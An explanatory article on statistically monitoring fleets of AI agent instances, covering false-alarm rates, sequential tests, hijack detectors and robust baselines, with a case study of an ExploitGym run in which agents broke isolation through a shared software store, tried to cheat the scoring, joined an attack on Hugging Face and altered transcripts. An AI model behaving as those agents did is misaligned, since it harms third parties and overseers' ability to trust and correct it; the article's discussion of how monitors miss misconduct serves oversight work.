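Copies of one model probably all recognise the same tests, which is a serious problem for comparing them. An instance that misleads only real customers could answer every probe just as its peers do, and the comparison would not detect it. Probes built from real conversations should be harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, which uses production conversations to test new models, warns that artificial test data can contain obvious cues. But it still considers traditional tests better for rare but severe risks, which a sample of ordinary conversations may not include.

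Random routing avoids the problem of instances recognising a test, because the customers and their tasks are real. Replay avoids it for the suspect instance, whose behaviour was recorded during live work. But the trusted copy might still recognise the replay as a test and behave unusually well, which would make a sound suspect look worse than it is.

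## How rare can misbehaviour be before false alarms swamp it?

An operator that has adjusted for workload or replayed tasks on a trusted copy still has to check every instance, and nearly all of them are sound. Even a small chance of a false alarm for each sound instance can produce more false alarms than true ones.

With 99.8% control limits, 1,000 sound instances give about two false alarms a month. Suppose one instance in the fleet misbehaves and the limits catch it 80% of the time. The operator should expect 0.8 true alarms and about 2 false ones, so about 29% of alarms are true. The general formula is

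share of alarms that are true = *m* × *d* / (*m* × *d* + (1 − *m*) × *a*)

where *m* is the share of instances that misbehave, *d* is the chance that a misbehaving instance raises an alarm, and *a* is the chance that a sound one does. The table keeps *d* at 80% and *a* at 0.2%.

| Instances that misbehave | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 29% |
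| 1 in 10,000 | 4% |

If 29% of alarms are true, the operator investigates three or four instances for each bad one it finds, which is manageable, but at 4% it investigates about 26. Overdispersion adds more false alarms. In the earlier example, it put about 37 sound instances outside the chance-only limits each month. With that many, only about 2% of alarms would be true, even if one instance in 1,000 were bad.

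A simple way to reduce false alarms is to wait for a second alarm. If false alarms come only from chance, a sound instance has about a 4 in a million chance of raising an alarm in both of two given months, while the misbehaving instance still has a 64% chance. But difficult customers can also make a sound instance raise repeated alarms, and waiting lets the misconduct continue for another month.

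### Limiting the share of false alarms

An operator can also decide in advance how many false alarms to tolerate. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) distinguishes the expected number of false detections, the chance of at least one, and the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of detections that are false. The false discovery rate is usually the most useful of these for an operator with a limited number of investigators.

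The standard way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The operator calculates a p-value for each instance, meaning the chance that a sound copy would get at least as many flags, and sorts the instances from the lowest p-value to the highest. It then finds the largest *k* for which

*k*-th lowest p-value ≤ *k* × *q* / *N*

where *q* is the tolerated false discovery rate and *N* is the number of instances, and investigates the first *k*. With *q* at 10% and 1,000 instances, a single instance standing out alone needs a p-value below 1 in 10,000, which in the invented fleet means at least 39 flags.

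The table shows what this costs if one instance averages 40 flags a month and the others average 20.

| Rule | Flags needed | False alarms per month | Chance of catching the bad instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper 99.8% limit | 34 | 2.6 | 85% |
| False discovery rate of 10% | 39 | 0.1 | 59% |
| At most a 5% chance of any false alarm | 40 | 0.05 | 52% |

The stricter rules remove nearly all the false alarms, but they miss the bad instance in over 40% of months. False-discovery control becomes less strict when more instances stand out. If 25 instances averaged 40 flags, the threshold would drop to about 35 flags, and each instance would have an 81% chance of being caught.

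In a month when every instance is sound, any alarm is false, so the procedure meets its 10% limit only if it raises no alarm in at least nine out of ten such months. Over enough months, a false alarm will still occur. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* therefore also derives a minimum for the expected time before false detections. Fleets grow as customers set up new instances, and *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) offers three procedures that control the false discovery rate as new data streams join. Both papers are statistical theory and include no tests on AI systems.

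### Detectors that score single sessions

Rare misconduct causes the same problem for software that scores one agent session at a time. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* measured this problem on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions, some of them hijacked by text hidden in tool outputs. One simple detector scored each session using the tools the agent called and ten measures of its behaviour, such as session length. Its AUROC was 0.879, so it gave a random hijacked session a higher score than a random harmless one about 88% of the time.

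At the chosen threshold, this detector caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions in the test. Half the test sessions were attacks, so about 80% of its alerts were correct. If 2% of sessions were attacks, 7.6% of alerts would be correct, with about 12 false alerts for each correct one. If 0.1% were attacks, about one alert in 250 would be correct.

The kind of harmless session matters about as much as the attack rate. With a 2% attack rate, 11.7% of alerts were true when the harmless sessions were ordinary, but only 3.9% were true when the harmless sessions resembled attacks. An instance that handles a lot of unusual but legitimate work would therefore trigger many more false alerts than other instances.

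Real misconduct may be much rarer than 2%. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding trajectories over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 trajectories, excluding any misconduct the monitor missed.

Detectors can also fail when agents start using new tools. To simulate this, the researchers hid some tool names from the detectors, as if those tools had been absent from the training data. A neural network that read the sequence of tool calls beat the simple detector when every tool name was visible, with an AUROC of 0.936, but fell to 0.674 when all were hidden. A detector that ignored tool names stayed at 0.830. The two performed equally well when about half the tool calls involved familiar tools. The neural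 network's false-alarm rate also rose from 4.5% to 73.7%, so an instance in a fleet could suddenly look hijacked after receiving a new set of tools. Training the network with some tool names randomly hidden kept its false-alarm rate between 5% and 7%.

The detectors trained on AgentDrift also failed on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, which contains recorded sessions from real models. Their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The same types of detector scored between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo, but the best scores partly reflected fixed phrases in the planted attacks, which real attackers would not have to use.

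AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, did carry over. It uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, and reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. But with Llama 3.3 as the language model, only 9.6% of its alerts would be correct at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share was 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift.

Even when most alerts are false, an operator can use them to compare instances by looking for one that gets more alerts than sound instances do. But the excess has to be larger than the chance variation in false alerts. With the simple detector, a sound instance would get about 384 alerts in 2,000 sessions. An instance with 2% of its sessions hijacked would get about 407, only 1.3 standard deviations more. The neural network raises fewer false alerts, so the same hijacking would put the instance 2.7 standard deviations above the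 count expected for a sound instance, provided its tools were familiar.

### From a score to an alarm

AUROC averages a detector's performance over every threshold, including many that would produce too many alerts to review. An operator needs the detector to work at one strict threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested whether monitors that read a model's activations can do this. In one test, a small Qwen agent had just read a tool result containing a planted instruction, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry it out. Each case ran ten times.

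One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual runs. Gao set its threshold on separate cases so that no more than 5% of cases should produce a false alarm in any of their ten runs. At that threshold, the monitor detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once. Two other monitors had thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms but produced 18.7% and 20.0%, probably because the test cases differed from those used to set the thresholds.

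This test was small. It used one model and one type of attack, and Gao had set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases in advance. The monitors did better at recognising high-stakes messages and predicting refusals, catching 64% and 72% of cases at the 5% setting. Those rates are still lower than most readers would expect from AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935.

False alarms also accumulate within a single task, as they do over repeated fingerprint tests. Gao calculates that with ten independent 5% chances of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is 40.1%. A typical instance in the invented fleet gets about 12 mistaken flags a month, so suspending each instance at its first flag would shut down the fleet.

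Setting a strict threshold requires many examples of sound behaviour. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most *α*, without assuming a bell curve or any other shape for the scores, an operator needs at least

log(0.05) / log(1 − *α*)

independent sound cases. That is 59 for a 5% rate. In a test with a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23, so the method set no threshold and raised no alarms, which Gao rightly does not count as success. For the 0.2% rate of the 99.8% limits, the formula gives about 1,500. The invented fleet has only 1,000 instances, so its operator has to rely on a statistical model of how sound instances vary.

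### Acts too rare to count

Some misconduct is so rare that an instance's monthly count is nearly always zero. Suppose an instance sends a customer's data to a stranger once in every 5,000 conversations. The chance that it does so at least once in a month's 2,000 conversations is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^2,000 ≈ 33%

An operator would need about 15,000 conversations, or seven and a half months of records, for a 95% chance of having at least one case to find. If the judge caught only 80% of cases, the operator would need more than nine months of records for the same chance of catching one.

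If every instance did this at the same rate, the fleet would produce about 400 cases a month. Pooling the records would make the behaviour obvious, but the cases would not single out any instance. By chance alone, about 670 instances would have no cases, 268 would have one, 54 would have two and eight would have three or more.

Comparing rates is especially slow when the judge makes occasional mistakes. If sound instances draw this kind of flag once in 10,000 conversations and one instance draws it twice as often, the operator would need roughly 100,000 conversations from that instance, or about four years of its work, to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference at a 5% false-alarm rate.

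However, one confirmed case is enough for a serious act such as leaking data, because the operator doesn't need to compare copies to know that it is wrong. At one mistaken flag per 10,000 conversations, the whole fleet would produce 200 a month, few enough that people could read them. Pooling is more useful for finding what the confirmed cases have in common, such as a tool or a document.

Pooling can also hide a problem that affects only one kind of work. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) introduced a mild drop in the quality of a language model's answers on one topic. A cheap judge scored every answer and a better one scored a sample. Separate monitors for each topic detected the drop, but a monitor that combined all topics never did, even when the better judge scored 30% of the answers.

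### Checking every day

Daily checks can catch misconduct before the end of the month, but they raise many more false alarms. If the operator recalculates each instance's running total on 20 working days and acts the first time it crosses the 95% limits, about 250 of 1,000 sound instances will raise an alarm, compared with 50 for a single monthly check.

Li tested an extreme case on a language-model judge, repeating a test with a 5% error rate after every new observation. The repeated test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. In streams that did change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

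Cumulative sum charts, which Aylin and colleagues used on doctors' death rates, allow for continuous checking. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the rule for updating the total *W* after each new record:

new *W* = max(0, old *W* + log(*f₁* / *f₀*))

Here *f₁* is the probability of the record if the instance is misbehaving, *f₀* is its probability if the instance is sound, and log is the natural logarithm. When the test is set to detect a rise in the flag rate from 1% to 2%, each flagged conversation adds log(0.02 / 0.01), or about 0.69, to the instance's total, and each unflagged one subtracts about 0.01. A sound instance's total tends to fall back to zero. A misbehaving instance's total rises by an average of 0.0039 per conversation.

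The operator raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold *b*, and a sound instance will then average at least *e*^*b* conversations before a false alarm. For no more than about one false alarm a month across the invented fleet, each instance should average 2 million conversations between false alarms, so *b* is 14.5. The delay before detecting the misbehaving instance is then roughly

14.5 / 0.0039 ≈ 3,700 conversations

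or nearly two months. The *e*^*b* rule is cautious, and an operator who found the threshold by simulation could probably cut the delay to about 2,000 conversations. Fewer false alarms cost relatively little extra time, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between them. Making false alarms 100 times rarer adds only about 1,200 conversations.

A cumulative sum chart will still raise a false alarm eventually. A test that is valid at any stopping time limits the chance of ever raising one. It works like a bet against the claim that the instance is sound, in which the operator starts with a stake of 1, doubles it after each flagged conversation and reduces it by about 1% after each unflagged one. The operator raises an alarm if the stake reaches 1/*α*. If the instance is sound, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most *α*, however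 often the operator looks. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the same threshold for monitoring a language model's work step by step, along with a variant that has a weaker guarantee but detects more.

*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the expected time to detection as log(1/*α*) divided by the average evidence per observation. Setting *α* at 0.1% means that on average no more than one in 1,000 sound instances would ever raise an alarm. Detecting the misbehaving instance then takes about 6.9 / 0.0039, or 1,800 conversations. A single test planned in advance would have an even chance of catching it after about 1,000 conversations. Being able to check at any time therefore adds about 800 conversations, or 12 days.

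The delay is longer if misconduct begins later. After 2,000 conversations without misconduct, the stake has typically shrunk to about 0.002, and recovering the loss takes another 1,600 conversations. The cumulative sum chart avoids this extra delay because its total never falls below zero.

These guarantees hold only if sound instances behave as assumed. A sound instance that gets 30 flags a month instead of 20 because its customers are difficult would raise an alarm in the betting test after about nine months on average. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that conversations are also not independent, because users adapt to earlier answers and tools create feedback. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), a study of forecasts rather than language models, detectors of this family raised alarms in all 135 runs because the data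 did not meet their assumptions. The paper recommends publishing the number of alarms on clean data alongside any such guarantee.

A change in the judge can also trigger false alarms. To detect such changes, Li has the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of examples that people have already labelled. If the scores shift, the judge has changed. This check correctly identified a switch from one version of Google's Gemini to another in all 60 runs.

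### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

People make fewer mistakes than a judge but can read far less. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

judge's rate on unread cases + (people's rate − judge's rate) on cases that people read

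Suppose the judge finds errors in 5% of the cases people haven't read. In the sample people have read, the judge also finds errors in 5%, but people find them in only 3%. The estimate subtracts the two-point difference from the judge's rate on the unread cases, which gives 3%. This correction removes the judge's bias on average, however poor the judge is, as long as the sample people read is random. The method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began exceeds the normal rate by more than a set tolerance. The bound is valid whenever monitoring stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the results so far.

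In their language-model experiment, a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions from several benchmarks. At each step, the monitor received one question labelled with the correct answer and 15 labelled only by another language model. From step 200, the researchers added questions that Qwen2-VL-2B could not answer, and the true average error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. The combined method raised its alarm about 220 steps later, compared with about 250 steps for correct answers alone.

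A better labelling model helped more. In a version that adjusts how much it relies on the automatic labels, the alarm came at about step 509 with the weakest labelling model and step 450 with GPT-4.1. The false alarm rate stayed below the target throughout, but the default settings allow up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is too high for a fleet of 1,000.

The experiment followed one model whose errors became common, but misconduct in a fleet may stay rare. If people read 125 of an ordinary instance's 2,000 conversations (one in 16), and 0.5% of conversations contain real misconduct, they would usually find one case or none. That is too few to correct the judge's rate for that instance. Pooling human labels across similar instances would give a steadier correction, but only if the judge makes the same errors on all of them.

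## What happens when many instances misbehave together?

Peer comparison takes its baseline from the fleet and assumes that most instances behave properly. An operator's main difficulty is false alarms when misconduct is rare, but the comparison may produce no useful alarms when misconduct is common.

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 instances in the invented fleet start approving improper refunds, and their flag rate rises from 1% to 3%. They now average 60 flags a month, while the other 400 still average 20. Most instances have a rate of 3%, so the median rate is 3% too. At that rate the standard deviation is

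√(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 7.6

and a sound instance with 20 flags lies about 5 standard deviations below the median. The misbehaving instances look ordinary. An operator who investigates only high counts will find very little, and one who investigates outliers in both directions will mostly read the transcripts of sound instances.

The mean is no better, because it rises to 44 flags, which puts a typical sound instance 3.7 standard deviations below it and a typical misbehaving one only 2.4 above. The 99.8% limits would again single out mainly the sound instances. Widening the limits for overdispersion removes even that signal, because the software treats the gap between the two groups as normal variation. A typical sound instance is then 1.2 standard deviations below the mean and a typical misbehaving one 0.8 above it.

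A chart of the counts would show two clusters, one near 20 flags and the other near 60. To find out which cluster is working properly, the operator would have to read conversations from both.

### Why copies fail together

If each of 1,000 instances independently had a 1% chance of misbehaving in a given month, about ten would misbehave on average, and a misbehaving majority would be practically impossible. Shared causes can make a misbehaving majority much more likely. Suppose that one month in 60, on average, a new document or instruction reaches the fleet and makes 600 instances misbehave. Each instance still has a 1% chance of misbehaving in a given month, but a majority now misbehaves about once every five years.

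Copies of one model are more likely to misbehave together than machine parts are to fail together, since parts usually wear out independently. The copies have the same weights, so an input that makes one misbehave will probably do the same to others that receive it. Copies can also influence each other if they exchange messages or write to a place that others read.

### Breakdown points

Statisticians measure an estimate's resistance to bad data by its *breakdown point*, the smallest share of the records that can move the estimate any distance if those records take arbitrary values. The breakdown point is one half for the median and practically zero for the mean, which a single extreme record can move any distance.

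An instance can't have more flags than conversations, which limits how far it can shift the mean. If the judge flagged all 2,000 of one instance's conversations, the mean of the whole fleet would rise only from 20 to 22, but the mean for a customer with five instances would rise to 416. The median of those five would stay close to 20 with one or two bad instances, but not with three.

The table shows what happens to both measures as misconduct spreads through the fleet, if each misbehaving instance averages 60 flags.

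| Share of instances that misbehave | Mean flags | Median flags |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| 20% | 28 | 21 |
| 40% | 36 | 24 |
| 60% | 44 | 53 |
| 80% | 52 | 57 |

The median is the better baseline when up to 40% of instances misbehave, and the worse one from 60%. At 60%, the median is 53 flags instead of 60, because the instance in the middle of the ranking is a misbehaving one that drew fewer flags than most of the others misbehaving. A sound instance is still about 4.6 standard deviations below 53.

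When more than half of the instances misbehave in the same way, no method can be reliable if it treats every instance alike and uses only the number that behave each way. The misbehaving group is then the larger one, and the numbers do not show that it is the group to distrust.

### Why honest variety gives cover

A median also needs the sound members to be reasonably alike. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) studies this problem in federated learning, where many computers (workers) train one model together. Each worker calculates an update from its own data, and a central server combines the updates without seeing the data. Some workers may be faulty or malicious, and these can send any update.

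Their simplest example has no malicious workers. An odd number of workers each hold either +1 or −1, in nearly equal numbers. The true average is close to 0, but the median is whichever value more workers hold. The researchers found the same weakness when 20 honest workers trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others. Combining updates by their median gave 97.7% accuracy when all the workers had similar data, but only 80.4% when the data differed from worker to worker. Plain averaging still gave 98.8% in the second case.

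Malicious workers can exploit differences in workers' data by copying one honest worker's updates. In a test with 25 workers, five of them malicious, copying cut the median's accuracy to 64.3% when the workers' data varied, compared with 90.8% when the data were alike. The server cannot filter out the copies because they are identical to a legitimate update.

Karimireddy and colleagues also proved a limit on what any method can achieve. For every training algorithm, there is some set of workers for which its expected error is at least

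constant × *δ* × *ζ*² / *μ*

Here *δ* is the share of workers that may be malicious. *ζ*² is the largest allowed average squared distance between an honest worker's update and the average honest update, so it limits how much the honest workers differ. The proof assumes that each honest worker's loss, as a function of the model's settings, forms a smooth bowl with one lowest point, and *μ* is the bowl's minimum curvature. More data or longer training cannot remove the error.

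The proof compares two situations. In the first, every worker is honest, but a share *δ* of them have unusual data, which the best model should take into account. In the second, the same share are malicious and send exactly the updates that workers with unusual data would send, which the best model should ignore. The server receives identical updates in both situations, so it must produce the same model. Because the best model differs between the two situations, the server's model is wrong in at least one of them.

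The same argument works with flag counts. Suppose 100 instances have 60 flags each and the other 900 have 20 each. If all 1,000 are sound and the 100 have difficult customers, the average for sound instances is 24. If the 100 are misbehaving, it is 20. An operator who has only the counts must choose one baseline for both cases, and will be wrong by at least 2 flags in one of them. An error of 2 flags is tolerable, but the operator also cannot tell whether the 100 instances are misbehaving.

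This is why *ζ*² appears in the formula. If sound instances never had more than 35 flags, an instance with 60 would have to be misbehaving. The more the sound instances differ from one another, the more kinds of misconduct can be mistaken for unusual work.

The theorem concerns the error of a jointly trained model. It gives no detection rate for misbehaving agents, and the researchers did not test any. Its reasoning still applies to monitoring. If two situations produce the same records, no calculation on those records can tell them apart, but the operator can still collect better records. Reading transcripts or checking purchase dates can separate situations with identical counts. Likewise, Karimireddy and colleagues cite earlier methods that cope with varied workers when the server has all the training data.

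They also found an exception to the limit. If one model can fit every honest worker's data at once, the honest updates become more alike as training proceeds, and malicious ones stand out. The operator of a fleet can likewise look for a measure that should be the same for all sound instances, whatever their customers are like. The share of approved refunds that broke the shop's policy is a better candidate than the flag rate, because it should be near zero for a sound instance even if every customer is angry.

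Their practical remedy, bucketing, sorts the updates into small random groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages, which vary less than single updates. With groups of two, the median's accuracy in the copying test rose from 64.3% to 78.6%. But one misbehaving instance affects its whole group's average. If 10% of a fleet misbehaves, about 19% of random pairs contain a misbehaving instance, and if 30% misbehaves, about half do. Bucketing also improves only the baseline, so the operator would still have to compare each instance with that baseline separately.

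### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several hundred agents at OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts and the right to publish, subject to redactions.

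The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, each meant to work in isolation. Around 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared software store, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack between July 11 and 13. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR, they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it.

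The agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents also influenced each other. METR reports that they recognised the attack as outside their task but joined because they expected it to help their peers. Participation among agents using the board rose from about 20% to over 90% during July 11. A statistical test that treated these as hundreds of independent decisions would therefore be badly wrong.

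This test had some safeguards switched off, so it doesn't show how often agents in ordinary deployment would do the same. OpenAI reports that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products.

### Which agents would have looked abnormal?

The answer depends on the peer group. METR says only that tens of thousands of agents were launched, so the table uses an assumed total of 30,000. It also uses assumed figures for the share with unsolved tasks, 22% of all agents and 93% of the attackers. The first two rows are therefore only illustrations, while the figures in the last two come from METR's investigation.

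| Peer group | Number of agents | Share that joined the attack | Agents that look abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | 30,000 | 2% | The attackers |
| Agents with unsolved tasks | 6,600 | 10% | The attackers, less clearly |
| Agents that used the message board | 1,200 | 58% | Neither side |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% | Those that did not attack |

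The attackers look less unusual when agents with unsolved tasks are compared only with each other, because an impossible task causes misconduct. Comparing that group with all the other agents is more informative. On the same assumptions, only about 0.2% of agents with other tasks joined the attack, so an operator would have had a strong reason to examine the tasks.

Operators should not treat the message board's users as a peer group. The agents were supposed to be isolated, so using the board was already outside their instructions, and comparing its users only with each other would hide a consequence of that conduct. An operator might still group them this way unintentionally, because software that clusters agents by their actions would tend to put the board's users together. The few dozen long-standing users that stayed out of the attack would then be the outliers.

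A safer choice is to group agents by conditions that OpenAI set in advance, such as the model, the task and how much reasoning each agent was allowed. OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the board.

### The alerts OpenAI received

OpenAI's monitoring did raise alarms, both before and after the attack. The table follows OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

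| Date | What the monitoring revealed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Suspicious network activity, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the software store as a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| July 5 | An outage of the software store, caused by heavy agent activity; staff then found that someone had gained administrator access | Took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
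| July 19 | Unusual account activity in the research systems | Stopped the ExploitGym runs and found the link to Hugging Face on July 20 |

The attack happened between the second and third alerts. Hugging Face publicly disclosed it on July 16, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents.

These alerts came from security tools and an outage, not from comparing agents with one another. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the attack and led staff to the message board, so the failure at that point was in the response. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognise the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

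OpenAI has a monitor that reads agents' reasoning and actions, and has since extended it to the training and testing of frontier models. OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it made that assessment after it knew what to look for, and the report gives no false-alarm rate. With tens of thousands of agents, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce hundreds of false alerts.

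### Unreliable records

Every comparison depends on accurate records, and METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The alterations it found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true if those logs are different records from the transcripts METR received.

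Altered records can distort a peer comparison in two ways. If an instance hides 40 of its 60 flags, it looks average. If many instances hide flags, the fleet's baseline also falls, and well-behaved instances with difficult customers start to look suspicious.

Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. Most of METR's transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its working environment had been reset. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

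A fleet operator who uses the same model as both worker and judge takes a risk, because whatever makes the instances misbehave may also make the judge excuse them. METR took this risk when it had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, analyse transcripts that were far too long for people to read. The model's summaries often adopted an agent's view of events uncritically, and one failed to make clear that an action was malicious. METR found no deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have noticed any.

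### References outside the fleet

A trusted earlier version of the model gives a baseline that doesn't depend on how many current instances are behaving well. If it averages 20 flags on the same work, each of the 600 misbehaving instances has a flag count about 9 standard deviations above that average.

But the earlier version may have the same flaw. OpenAI reviewed past training and found that some of its models had occasionally learned to improvise ways of contacting other agents. The more serious cases increased sharply during one training run that contributed to the research model, so a version saved late in that run would have been a poor reference. Probes on a trusted copy running alone would also miss behavior that begins only when agents can reach each other.

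Replacing the model may not stop the misbehavior if the agents' environment stays the same. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the software store and used it to regain administrator access. An operator who replaces a misbehaving fleet therefore also needs to clear its shared files and memory.

Fixed rules don't depend on a majority either. If isolated agents must not exchange messages, a single message breaks the rule, whether 1 agent or 1,200 agents are involved. But such a rule can be hard to apply. The agents needed the software store for legitimate work, so banning its use would have stopped the test. A useful rule would have had to distinguish fetching software from leaving messages. Staff must also act on a violation, which they did not do on June 27.

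Comparing the fleet with its own past works very well for detecting sudden changes. When 600 instances move to a 3% flag rate, the fleet's daily total rises from about 670 flags to about 1,470, while chance usually shifts the total by about 26. The operator would notice within a day, but would still have to check whether a change in the judge or the customers had caused the rise.

Gradual changes are harder to detect. If five more instances began to misbehave each month, the monthly total would rise by 200 flags, about as much as it typically varies by chance between months. If the operator kept updating the baseline, it would absorb the increase, so it is worth keeping an old baseline as well. The old baseline must be free of misbehaviour. OpenAI's agents posted their first known message in the software store on May 12, so a baseline taken from June would have included messages between supposedly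 isolated agents as normal behaviour.

All these comparisons need records that the agents cannot alter. A separate system that the agents cannot access should record events as they happen. OpenAI concluded that no single control is enough, because models may attack the controls. It plans to use several independent layers of monitoring.

Investigators can also check two independent records of the same events against each other. A mismatch is suspicious whatever the rest of the fleet is doing, and a match can be just as useful. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had recorded the address of OpenAI's software store during its own investigation.
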